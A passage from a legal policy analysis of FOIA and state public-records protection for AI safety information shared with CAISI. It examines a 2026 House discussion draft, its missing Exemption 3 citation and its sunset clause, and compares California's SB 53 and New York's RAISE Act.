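Only Congress can create that exemption. Under a 2009 amendment to FOIA, a new statute qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it cites 5 U.S.C. 552(b)(3). The statute must also either leave the agency no discretion to release the information or specify what the agency may withhold. The PCII and cooperative research protections predate the amendment, so they didn't need the citation.

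A 2026 proposal shows how easily drafters can miss this. On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would put CAISI on a statutory footing and make the largest developers hire independent auditors that CAISI had licensed. It treats three kinds of information differently:

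| What CAISI receives | Protection from FOIA | Limits on use |
|---|---|---|
| Information that companies share for CAISI's testing and research | Exempt, with the required citation | No federal, state, local or tribal government may use it to regulate the activity it concerns |
| Compulsory reports of serious safety incidents | No exemption of their own, but only staff who need to know may see them | None specific to these reports, and state attorneys general may choose to receive them |
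| Auditors' reports and supporting material | Exempt under "section 552", without the required citation | None specific to these reports, and CAISI may refer problems for enforcement |

A journalist who wanted an auditor's report could argue that the missing citation left the exemption without effect. The government would answer that Congress had plainly meant to exempt the reports, and that the 2009 Congress couldn't dictate how later Congresses write laws. Adding "(b)(3)" to the sentence would avoid the dispute.

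The clause would protect shared information much more broadly than PCII does. A company wouldn't need to show any link to infrastructure or wait for validation, so its AI acceleration data would qualify. But the clause doesn't preserve legal privilege, keep the information out of private lawsuits or cover results that CAISI produces itself.

The draft may also contradict itself. It lists reviewing audit reports among CAISI's duties, and it bans regulatory use of information that companies provide in connection with those duties. A developer could therefore argue that the ban protects its audit reports, even though the draft also directs CAISI to refer problems in them to the attorney general.

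The section that protects shared information would expire three years after enactment. Unlike CISA 2015, the draft has no clause that continues to protect information companies shared before the expiry. A developer that shared a secret in the first year might therefore have only the general law to rely on in the fourth.

Soon after the draft's release, many observers thought it unlikely to pass, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. On July 23 the sponsors introduced a separate bill on frontier models, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). It was still in committee in early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

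### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The largest developers must also send it summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The law exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records act. But the state may pass incident reports to other agencies and the federal government after considering the risk to trade secrets and security. The law also has no general ban on using those reports against the developer.

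New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, and will require large developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. At a minimum, the state's general records law will let officials withhold trade secrets and company information whose release would cause substantial competitive injury. That resembles the test the Supreme Court dropped for federal records in *Argus Leader*, so a developer might have to prove harm under New York law that it wouldn't have to prove under federal law.

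These laws protect only what developers send to the states, so they would not protect CAISI's files. For three years, the federal draft would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, but states could still regulate models after release. Courts would probably have to decide which parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act remain in force.
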